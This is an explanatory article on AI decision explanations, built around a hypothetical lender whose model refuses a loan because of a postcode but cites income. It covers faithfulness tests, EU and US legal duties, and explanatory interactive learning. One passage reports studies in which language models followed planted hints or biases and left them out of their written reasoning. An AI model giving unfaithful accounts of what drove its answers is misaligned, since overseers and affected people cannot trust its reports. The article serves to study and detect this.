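# Training AI systems to revise their explanations in response to human feedback and institutional requirements

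## What an AI explanation is and what it means to revise one

An explanation of an AI system's output is any statement or display of why the system produced it. It can be a list of inputs with their weights, a sentence in a letter, or the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Developers can change these explanations by training the system further. They may want explanations that readers find clearer, that comply with a law or a company's written policy, or that match what drove the decision. These aims can conflict, since readers may well prefer a false reason.

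A hypothetical lender uses a language model to approve or refuse loan applications and to write each applicant a letter giving the reason. One applicant, who earns £28,000 a year and asks to borrow £10,000, gets a refusal that cites low income. The lender's analysts then rerun the application, changing one fact at a time. The model still refuses when they raise the income to £36,000, but it approves when they keep the original income and change the postcode to one across the river. The letter does not mention the postcode, even though changing it reversed the decision.

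### Four forms of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each input a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute the scores. The most direct is to delete or replace one input and measure how much the output changes. Suppose the lender's model rates each application between 0 and 1 and approves at 0.5. The other postcode raises the applicant's rating from 0.35 to 0.80, and the higher income raises it only to 0.38, so the attribution is −0.45 for postcode and −0.03 for income. Other methods measure how steeply the output responds to tiny changes in an input, or average an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. Because each input is scored separately, neither score would show if low income counted against people only in certain postcodes.

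A *counterfactual* is a changed version of an input that someone can run to see whether the output changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to people. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible. For the lender, a true counterfactual would be "With the same income and a postcode across the river, you would have got the loan."

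A counterfactual explanation claims that a particular edit to the input would change the model's prediction. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on the edited input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested language models that wrote counterfactuals for their own predictions. Larger models were much more likely to propose edits that changed the prediction.

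Even a true counterfactual explanation can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old who learns that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000 to be approved, and plans to save for two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. Both assumptions can be false if the model has a jagged boundary between approval and refusal, and she can't tell this from the explanation.

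A *free-text explanation* gives the reason in ordinary sentences, as the lender's letter does: "Your income is too low for the amount you requested." It is a *self-explanation* if the model that made the decision also writes it. Often the model decides first and then writes the explanation from the application and the decision. It can therefore justify a refusal with a reason that is common in refusals, even if that reason didn't affect the decision.

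A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. The lender's model might write: "The applicant earns £28,000 and wants to borrow £10,000. Repayments would leave little margin, so the loan should be refused." Sun notes that researchers introduced the technique mainly to make models more accurate. The model reads its own reasoning when it answers, so the text can shape the decision. But the model also reads the application, including the postcode, which can influence the answer or the reasoning itself.

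### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually influenced the output. *Plausibility* is the degree to which it seems reasonable to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The lender's letter is plausible but unfaithful. Applicants expect lenders to look at income, so they have no reason to doubt the letter. The attribution that puts the postcode at −0.45 is faithful, but most applicants would find it implausible because a street has no obvious bearing on whether someone repays a loan.

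*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers often confused faithfulness with plausibility, and that doing so is dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model got there. The paper also concluded that people's ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This limitation applies to any training from human feedback on explanations.

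An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

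The true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so researchers test an explanation by checking what it predicts. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 model misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. One possible explanation was that the parameter names, "max" and "min", suggested a range that the code did not produce. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts. The lender's analysts ran a similar test when they swapped the postcode. An explanation's *simulatability* is how well it helps someone predict the results of such edits. These tests show what the output depends on, but they do not show what the model computes between input and output.

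### What language models leave out

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, the texts that language models respond to. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority figure, or labelled the answers in worked examples according to a pattern of positions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found omissions without planted cues in seven language models that decided on loans, job candidates and university admissions. They wrote paired versions of each application that differed in one attribute, then looked for attributes that affected decisions but were seldom cited in the reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise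 identical applicants. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it in only 12.4% of cases. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

The effects Arcuschin and colleagues found are much smaller than the invented lender's, mostly between two and six percentage points, and an unmentioned factor can be legitimate. The models they tested date from 2025, but newer models also leave out factors that influenced their answers. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication run on Redwood Research's automated research system, planted hints in questions for thirty models. All of them followed some of the wrong hints, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed. OpenAI shows only a summary of those models' reasoning,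 so the full reasoning may mention some hints that the summary leaves out.

### How training changes a model

A language model first learns from large amounts of text, and developers then train it further to shape how it behaves. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they give it examples of the desired output and adjust it to make such outputs more likely. The lender could have its staff write a thousand sample letters. The model would learn their tone and layout, and if the letters all cited income, it would learn to cite income too, even if other factors had decided the cases.

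*Preference training* starts from people's choices between outputs. In its best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems whose goals are hard to specify. Writing a clear, considerate refusal letter is one such problem. But Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that applicants who choose between two letters are judging plausibility.

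*Reinforcement learning* in general makes outputs with higher scores more likely, and the scores can come from a program or an experiment as well as from people. This is useful for training faithfulness, which has no fixed answer key to copy from. Whether "your postcode" is the right reason depends on what this particular model does with postcodes, and that may shift during training. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) therefore recompute the reward at each step from the model's own behaviour in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

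Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's output. Arcuschin and colleagues used one to decide whether a chain of thought cited an attribute, and it was right 84% of the time when checked against human annotators. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models and found that a judge can be consistent and still be bad. Two of them gave nearly identical verdicts on every rerun but strongly favoured answers in a particular position. On a standard set of human comparisons, the best judge matched the human verdict in 85% of the pairs that people had not called a tie. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.51. Training against a judge rewards whatever the judge favours, including its biases.

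### Changing the words or changing the decision

Suppose the lender now accepts that its letter was wrong. It can change the words, change how the model decides, or change both.

Rewording the letter can make it accurate, which may be all that a legal duty to give reasons requires. The applicant learns that her postcode led to the refusal and can contest it or go to another lender. But rewording doesn't change how the system decides, so she still has no loan, and the next applicant from her street will probably be refused too. Training the system on wording can also make matters worse, because a warmer and more detailed letter about income would please readers and hide the role of the postcode better.

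Training can improve explanations of a model's decisions without changing how the model makes them, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They kept one model fixed and ran experiments on it, such as deleting part of a prompt to see whether the answer changed. They then trained explainer models, some of which started as copies of the fixed model, to state the results.

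That separation is harder to keep in a system like the lender's, where one model both decides and writes the letter. Training the model on letters adjusts parameters it also uses to make decisions. The lender would have to rerun a batch of old applications afterwards to check whether any decisions had changed.

Changing the decision process means changing how the model weighs its inputs, and users can do this through an explanation. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system called EluciDebug, which sorted email into work and personal. It showed users the words behind each decision and how much each word counted, and let them raise or lower a word's weight. With ordinary feedback, users could only have said that a colleague's message about baseball was personal, without controlling which words the system used to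 recognise the next such message.

If the lender retrains its model to ignore postcodes and rely on income, the applicant gets a decision on grounds the lender can defend. The old letter, which cited income, may then become faithful without being reworded. But if the retrained model relies on existing debts instead, the letter is still false. The model might also infer the postcode from something correlated with it, such as the branch where the applicant banks, in which case neither the decision nor the letter has improved.

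Changing both the decision process and the explanation takes the most work. The lender has to remove the postcode's influence first, then train the system to write letters that match the new process, because its tests of the old process no longer apply. If that succeeds, applicants get a decision made on acceptable grounds and an accurate explanation of it. Earlier refusals still stand until someone reopens them, and an accurate letter about an income threshold does not show that the threshold is sensible.

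## Turning laws and policies into tests an explanation can pass or fail

Before the lender trains its model to write better letters, it has to decide what would make a letter better. EU and US law already settle part of this by entitling many refused applicants to reasons. But the laws use phrases such as "meaningful information" and "principal reasons", which someone has to turn into tests before anyone can train or check a model against them. Suppose the lender, which makes its loans in pounds, also lends in Austria and the United States, so that both sets of rules apply to it.

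### What the laws require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) extends this right to decisions that a system makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The organisation must give a person who asks "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union read the scope of such decisions broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. Under that judgment, a credit agency's score itself counts as a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

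The Court addressed what this information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. An Austrian court held that the agency had broken the GDPR, since it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor adequately explained why it couldn't. When she tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

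The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the computation would do. The Court added that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation. An agency that believes the information contains trade secrets must show it to the data protection authority or a court rather than withhold it, and that body then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

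On this reading, the lender's letter probably fails, because it describes a procedure, comparing income with the loan amount, that did not decide this applicant's case. The analysts' finding from swapping the postcode is much closer to what the Court described.

EU law also has a rule specifically for loans, Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. If a creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing of personal data, the applicant can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the processing's logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review. Górski points out that the threshold is lower than in the GDPR, because automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment.

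The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has two relevant articles. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply instructions and make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. For the lender, this would help loan officers more than applicants. Article 86 lets people who believe that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. It does not apply where other EU law already provides such a right. Górski concludes that it therefore does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides one.

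US law is older and in some ways more exact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires a lender that refuses credit to give its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the key passages of the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

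This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, and the lender's letter breaks it. Yet the letter looks normal, because Regulation B's sample form includes insufficient income for the amount of credit requested among the common reasons for refusal that lenders can tick.

Even a lender that wants to comply has some freedom in choosing which reasons are "principal". The commentary doesn't require a particular method, but it gives two examples. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Suppose a simple scorecard gives an applicant 40 points for income and 30 for credit history. People who barely passed averaged 44 and 42, so by the first method she falls further short on credit history (12 points, against 4 for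 income). All applicants averaged 60 and 45, so by the second she falls further short on income (20 points, against 15 for credit history). Either method is acceptable under the commentary, so the lender's letter could list either reason first.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing applicants with people near the approval line. They examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed. It divides the gap between an applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among groups of related factors, then reports the largest shares. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Comparing an applicant with such a strong profile could point her to shortfalls she didn't need to close to be approved. The procedure also allows a reference close to the line, which would show her where she missed approval.

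### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of the AI Act in July 2026. The dates for the GDPR and the American rules did not change.

| Duty | Who gets the explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person concerned, on request | Applies, since 25 May 2018 |
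| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The loan applicant, on request | National laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected, on request | Not postponed by name; general start date 2 August 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The refused applicant | Applies |

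The December 2027 date applies to the stand-alone uses that Annex III of the AI Act lists as high-risk, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The postponed duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The wording of Article 86 leaves it unclear whether the article applies yet. It is outside the chapter whose duties the EU postponed, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers decisions that rely on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the EU postponed the article that classifies those systems as high-risk. An applicant could argue that the list in Annex III is enough to identify the systems, while a lender could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027. Since Article 86 may not cover credit decisions at all, the lender would do better to prepare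 for the GDPR and the directive.

The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that companies put into service before the new start date, unless the system's design later changes significantly. Separate rules apply to public authorities. A lender that launches its model in early 2027 might stay outside Article 13 for years, then come under it by retraining the model. The wording doesn't settle whether retraining only the part that writes the letters would be a significant change.

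In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the credit rules, made clear that lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are complex and hard to interpret. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the bureau withdrew both circulars in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal of guidance, but the statute and the official commentary still stand. Separately, a 2026 rule narrowed Regulation B by removing the effects test, under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The rule kept the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. An applicant who suspects that her postcode served as a proxy for her race now has a harder case under Regulation B, and she depends more on learning what the lender's model used.

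### Why the legal texts are not yet tests

The AI Act uses harmonised standards to turn broad duties into technical requirements. A high-risk system that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply. The Commission asked European standards bodies to write them in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. So companies have no official test of whether their explanations will satisfy Article 13.

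Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight European experts about this gap between December 2024 and March 2025. One said that the Act does not specify "what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable", and others asked for a clearer definition of compliance. There was also no agreed meaning of "explainability". Several thought it had to depend on the reader, and one considered SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method, too technical for most users. Their main worry was that companies unable to tell what the law requires may produce low-effort explanations just to look compliant. The experts wanted rules for each sector and supervised trials in which companies could test their approach without penalty.

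Eight interviews can't show how common these views are. The researchers had contacted 50 people, and only one of the eight who took part was a legal expert. Some worked for firms that sell AI or advice about it, which have their own reasons to want detailed guidance. But the missing standards support the interviewees' main complaint.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, offer one way to fill the gap. They have experts assess the properties of explanation methods that work on any model, then combine the assessments into a score for each method's compliance with the AI Act. The score could help the lender choose a method, but it would not show whether a particular letter is true, because a method with a good score can still give a wrong reason. To check that, the lender needs tests it can run on the letters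 themselves.

### An experiment in writing a policy that engineers can't evade

*Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2024) describes a ten-week experiment in which Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues tried to write such requirements from scratch. A sociology student drafted a policy on explanations, and a computer science student tried to comply with it for models that predicted things like heart disease, sepsis and loan defaults. The computer science student often tried to cheat as well, by building an obviously bad model or explanation that still met the policy's wording. After a week of background reading, this cycle ran weekly for seven weeks. Academics from both fields advised the students.

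The first drafts were easy to meet and achieved little. One required developers of medical AI to disclose the "presence and general functional nature" of a tool in plain language. The engineers did not know what to write beyond the model's name and the fact that it was in use. The same draft required the "confidence" of each output, and the engineers wanted to know whether that meant the model's own probability, the reliability of the explanation or overall accuracy. The next draft used more technical language but was still ambiguous. A later one relied on "industry best practices", but there were no agreed ones, and the team eventually dropped the idea.

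Strict rules about form did no better. One draft limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type to keep out long and evasive ones. The engineers could not fit adequate information into that space, and the limit also ruled out charts. When the team removed the limit, the explanations became longer and easier to understand.

The attempts at cheating were useful because people recognised bad explanations before they could define good ones. In one case, the engineering student trained a sepsis model on unbalanced data, then explained that it gave heavy weight to age in people over 50 because sepsis is more common among them. The policy side sensed a problem and exposed the bias by asking questions. Nahar and colleagues suggest that regulators might also be able to recognise bad explanations in this way. If so, a company could collect explanations that its reviewers reject and write a test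 to catch each one, without first agreeing on an ideal explanation.

The exchange also exposed purposes that nobody had written into the drafts. For example, the policy side wanted explanations that people could act on. An early explanation of a heart disease prediction stressed age and sex. When the engineers later added a chart that also showed the contribution of cholesterol, the policy side much preferred it, because a patient can do something about cholesterol.

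In the sixth week, the team began asking how a developer would ensure that users did not misunderstand the output. Accuracy figures and attribution charts did not measure users' understanding. A policy can require a certain reading level, but the only way to find out whether people understood the output is to ask them. The team concluded that studies with human readers should count as evidence of compliance alongside technical measurements.

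By the seventh week, the draft specified its audiences and its purpose. It required a guide at an eighth-grade reading level, examples of proper use and misuse, an explanation of the individual decision, and a way for affected people to report misuse. It still did not require proof that the explanations worked. The lender could largely meet these requirements with a simple, friendly letter about income.

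The researchers did not settle on a single policy to recommend, and they present their findings as hypotheses. A company with money at stake would also look harder for loopholes than two students with supportive advisers, so the study is a weak test of whether a policy resists evasion. The weekly routine of drafting, attacking and revising is still worth copying, including by companies that write internal specifications for their own models.

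### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski objects to using technical descriptions of a model to comply with these laws. Such descriptions began as a way for developers to find bugs, and in earlier studies lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that an AI system had highlighted as important. An applicant can do nothing with the fact that income had a weight of 0.4, yet a company can hand over that number and claim to have complied, which Górski calls a regulatory fiction.

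Górski calls the alternative justifiable AI. It borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. Judges aren't expected to report the mental process behind a ruling, but they must set out the facts and the law and connect them in an argument that the parties can challenge. A bank should likewise set out the facts of the application, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and the reasoning that connects them. It should not justify a decision merely by citing its scoring system's result, just as a Polish court may not decide a case merely by citing an expert witness's conclusion.

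A justification can be excellent and have nothing to do with the decision. The lender could write an accurate page on affordability, quoting its lending policy and showing that repayments on £10,000 would strain an income of £28,000, even though the model would have approved the same person if they lived across the river. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the US Congress required lenders to give reasons partly on the theory that lenders who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. If a lender may give any respectable reason, it can refuse people because of a protected characteristic and cite something harmless.

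The comparison with judges also leaves out the fact that a higher court can review a judge's reasons and later litigants can rely on them. If a judge ruled that an income of £28,000 was too low, someone with £36,000 could use the ruling to argue for a different result. The lender's letter doesn't constrain its model in this way, since the model also rejects the application at £36,000. Someone has to check stated reasons against the system's behaviour before those reasons can constrain the system as a judge's reasons constrain a court.

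This check becomes more important under Górski's proposed remedy, in which a language model writes the justification from the case details and the output of technical explanation methods, supported by a layer of logical rules. Górski acknowledges that such models can state false information as fact. The lender came to send a false justification because it already uses a model that writes convincing ones.

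The reply does not answer the other half of the objection. "We refused you because of your postcode" is a faithful explanation, but it does not justify the refusal. Under Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, a lender must assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It is hard to see how living on one side of a river qualifies. A faithful letter would give the applicant her strongest argument, and the lender would have to consider whether it can defend the decision at all. So the lender needs to establish what caused the refusal first, and then either justify that ground or change how the model decides.

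### Five tests for the lender's letter

Together, the laws and the experiment suggest five properties the lender can test. The percentages and sample sizes below are illustrations, and no law or regulator has set them.

| Requirement | Test | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Replace each fact in turn with a value typical of people just above the approval line, and see which change raises the rating most | Reruns of 500 randomly chosen refusals | The letter names the most influential fact in 95% of cases (illustrative) |
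| Specific | Look for a named factor, and for stock phrases such as "internal policy" or "insufficient score" | A check of every letter before it goes out | Every letter names a factor, and none relies on a stock phrase (from Regulation B) |
| Understandable | Ask people like the applicants what led to the refusal and what might change it | Answers from 100 readers who have not seen the system | 80% give the meaning the lender intended (illustrative) |
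| Contestable | Plant an error in a test application, then see whether someone with only the letter finds it and gets it corrected | Records of 50 planted errors | A person reviews every challenge (from EU law); testers get 90% of the errors corrected (illustrative) |
| Actionable | Change the facts the letter cites by realistic amounts and rerun the model | Reruns of the same 500 refusals | Some such change reverses the decision in 90% of cases, or the letter says that none would (illustrative) |

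The letter about income fails the first test, because changing the postcode raised the applicant's rating far more than the higher income did. A lender that reached the 95% mark could still be breaking the law, because 25 out of 500 letters could give the wrong main reason, and Regulation B's commentary has no allowance for a small share of false notices. The lender can still use the mark to identify models that are too unreliable to release. It should also choose how to measure faithfulness before it sees any results, because different measures can give different results for the same explanation.

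The letter easily passes the second and third tests because it names a factor, and nearly every reader would understand that the lender considered the income too low. These are also the tests a lender can train a model to pass with the least effort. Regulation B rules out vague reasons, such as failing to reach a qualifying score, but a specific reason can still be false.

To apply the fourth test to the letter, suppose a clerk mistyped the applicant's postcode and she lives across the river. With the right postcode, she would have got the loan. A letter about income gives her no reason to check her address, so she would probably send her payslips, and a reviewer would confirm that her income was recorded correctly. The GDPR gives people subject to fully automated decisions the right to have a human intervene, and the directive lets loan applicants request a review, but neither right helps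 much if the letter leads the reviewer to check the wrong fact.

The letter also fails the fifth test, which checks whether some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision (researchers call this recourse validity). The applicant has a rating of 0.35 and needs 0.5, but an extra £8,000 of income adds only 0.03. If her rating kept rising at that rate, she would have to earn about £68,000, well over twice her present income. US law doesn't require the lender to tell her any of this, since a notice need not explain how a factor counted against her. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment comes closer to requiring this, because it treats the effect of a change in the data as a possible form of explanation.

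A letter that cited the postcode would pass the first four tests, but it would pass the fifth only if moving house counts as a realistic change. If the lender decides it doesn't, the lender has to tell the applicant that nothing they can reasonably do would change the result. Sending that letter would be uncomfortable, and might persuade the lender to change the model.

The lender should release a letter only if it passes all five tests, rather than combine the results into one score. The present letter passes two, and the lender could raise a combined score by making the letter even easier to read without making it more accurate.

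The lender's staff should then look for ways to cheat the tests, as the engineering student did with each draft policy. They could, for example, list every fact in the application. Such a letter always names the most influential fact, so it passes the first test while telling the applicant almost nothing. Regulation B's commentary discourages this and says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The lender could set a limit of four and require the most influential fact to come first. Someone might then try a broad label such as "your personal circumstances", which covers both income and address. To prevent that, the lender would have to require each reason to name a single fact that the applicant can look up and correct.

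## Correcting the evidence a classifier relies on

The lender's letter fails because of how the model decides, so the lender may want to fix the model before rewording the letter. Marking a refusal as wrong won't stop the model from using postcodes. In *explanatory interactive learning*, people see the model's reason along with each output and can correct the reason during training. Researchers developed the practice for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse".

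Correcting the evidence a classifier relies on is most useful when the model gives right answers for wrong reasons. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe a hospital model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma had received better care, so their records showed better outcomes. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

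### Turning a correction into training data

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced a procedure called CAIPI that works with almost any classifier. It starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones, then repeats five steps:

1. The program chooses a case from the pool, typically one the model is unsure about, because its label will be the most informative.
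2. The model predicts a label, and an explanation method shows which features counted most. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model near that case.
3. A person checks both. If the prediction is wrong, they give the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, they mark the features that should not have counted.
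4. For each marked feature, the program generates counterexamples. These are copies of the case with the same label, in which the marked feature takes other values and everything else stays the same.
5. The program adds the case and its copies to the training data and retrains the model.

Suppose the model refuses a loan to a man whose debts justify a refusal, but its explanation gives most weight to his postcode. The loan officer marks the postcode as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds copies of his application with other postcodes to the training data, all labelled "refuse". His postcode no longer helps the model predict the label in these cases, but his debts still do.

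The applicant who earns £28,000 is a harder case. If the officer thinks she should have got the loan, the officer supplies only the right label under CAIPI, and the model might learn an exception for people like her while still using postcodes for other applicants. If the officer thinks the refusal was right and marks the postcode, the copies will teach the model to refuse her in either postcode. CAIPI can make the model treat the two postcodes alike, but the officer has to decide whether she should get the loan.

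Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. In the training pictures, the shade of a square in one corner indicated the right answer. In the test pictures, the shade was random. Without corrections, the model classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. One counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and more counterexamples raised it above 85%. The annotator was a program that marked the square in every training picture without error.

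Corrections worked less well when the model was a poor fit for the intended rule. In another simulation, two rules about the colours of a few pixels gave the same labels, and the corrections favoured one of them. The corrections had little effect on a standard linear classifier, which could spread its weight over both rules, but they clearly steered a version designed to use few features.

Teso and Kersting also asked 17 students to judge a system that was learning to classify tiny black-and-white images. The students watched three sessions with identical images, predictions and labels. Six believed the system had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations. Eleven believed it when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels, and two did when the explanations never settled on them. Teso and Kersting conclude that explanations help people trust a model appropriately. But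 only the explanations differed between sessions, so the highlighting alone changed the students' minds, and misleading highlights would presumably have been just as convincing.

### How reliable the corrections are

Real annotators make mistakes. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Each participant saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the participants' boxes covered 88% of the face on average in easy pictures and 62% in difficult ones. Participants did worse when the original box was wrong and needed correcting, covering 69% of the face compared with 80% when it was right. The order in which people saw the errors had only small effects on their feedback,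 although earlier work had suggested that seeing many errors early or late in a session would distort it.

Although a blurred face has a true position in the image, two loan officers could look at the same explanation and disagree about whether an applicant's branch or occupation should count in a loan decision.

The choice of cases can mislead people too. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, give the example of a model that must find 25 small clusters of red points among blue ones. After about ten examples, it has found a few clusters and confidently misclassifies the rest. A program that picks uncertain cases keeps selecting points at the edges of the clusters already found, where the model's predictions soon become accurate. The person sees a run of good predictions with good explanations and concludes that the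 model works everywhere.

Popordanoska and colleagues propose showing people a summary of the whole model and letting them choose the cases. In their simulations this helped find the missed clusters, although the simulated users were good at spotting weak regions. With the lender's model, the uncertain cases are those near the approval line. Officers who saw only those cases would miss applicants the model confidently refuses because of their postcodes, so the lender should also show them some randomly chosen cases.

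### Penalising the explanation

Ross and colleagues took a more direct route. They changed the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small, so that it also rises when the model is sensitive to a feature that someone has marked as irrelevant. For one training case, the loss is:

L = −log p(correct) + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual prediction error, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability.

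The second term is the explanation penalty. Aⱼ is 1 if a person has marked feature j as irrelevant in this case, and 0 otherwise. The expression after Aⱼ measures how steeply the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes changes when feature j changes slightly. Squaring this slope penalizes steep changes in either direction.

The third term discourages large weights in general, a standard precaution against fitting the training data too closely. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra terms count.

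As a small example, the lender might use a logistic model, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a rating p between 0 and 1. The postcode input is 0 for the applicant's side of the river and 1 for the other side. Her rating is 0.35 with the first input and 0.80 with the second, so the postcode weight w is about 2.0. With two classes, the slope inside the penalty is w(1 − 2p). For her application that is 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6, and its square is 0.36.

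If her training label is "refuse", the prediction error is −log 0.65, or 0.43. With λ₁ at 1, the two terms are about the same size, as Ross and colleagues recommend. Training can now reduce the loss by shrinking the postcode weight. If that weight falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, her penalty drops to about 0.02. The other postcode would then raise her rating only to 0.47, so it would no longer get her the loan.

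A weakness of the same formula is that it adds no penalty for applicants rated exactly 0.5, because the slope there is zero whatever the weight. These applicants are on the approval line, where a postcode can most easily change the decision. In a logistic model this matters little, because all applicants share one weight and the penalties from other applicants will shrink it. A neural network can respond differently to different applicants, so it might keep using the postcode for those near the line. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, also tested a variant that penalises the slope of the gap between the two classes' raw scores. For this logistic model that slope is always 2.0, so the penalty would not vanish at a rating of 0.5.

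Teso and colleagues point out that slopes are meaningful only for inputs that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel. A postcode coded as 0 or 1 has no values in between. A network's output could be flat around 0 and around 1 but steep between them, so the penalty would be close to zero even though swapping the postcode reversed the decision.

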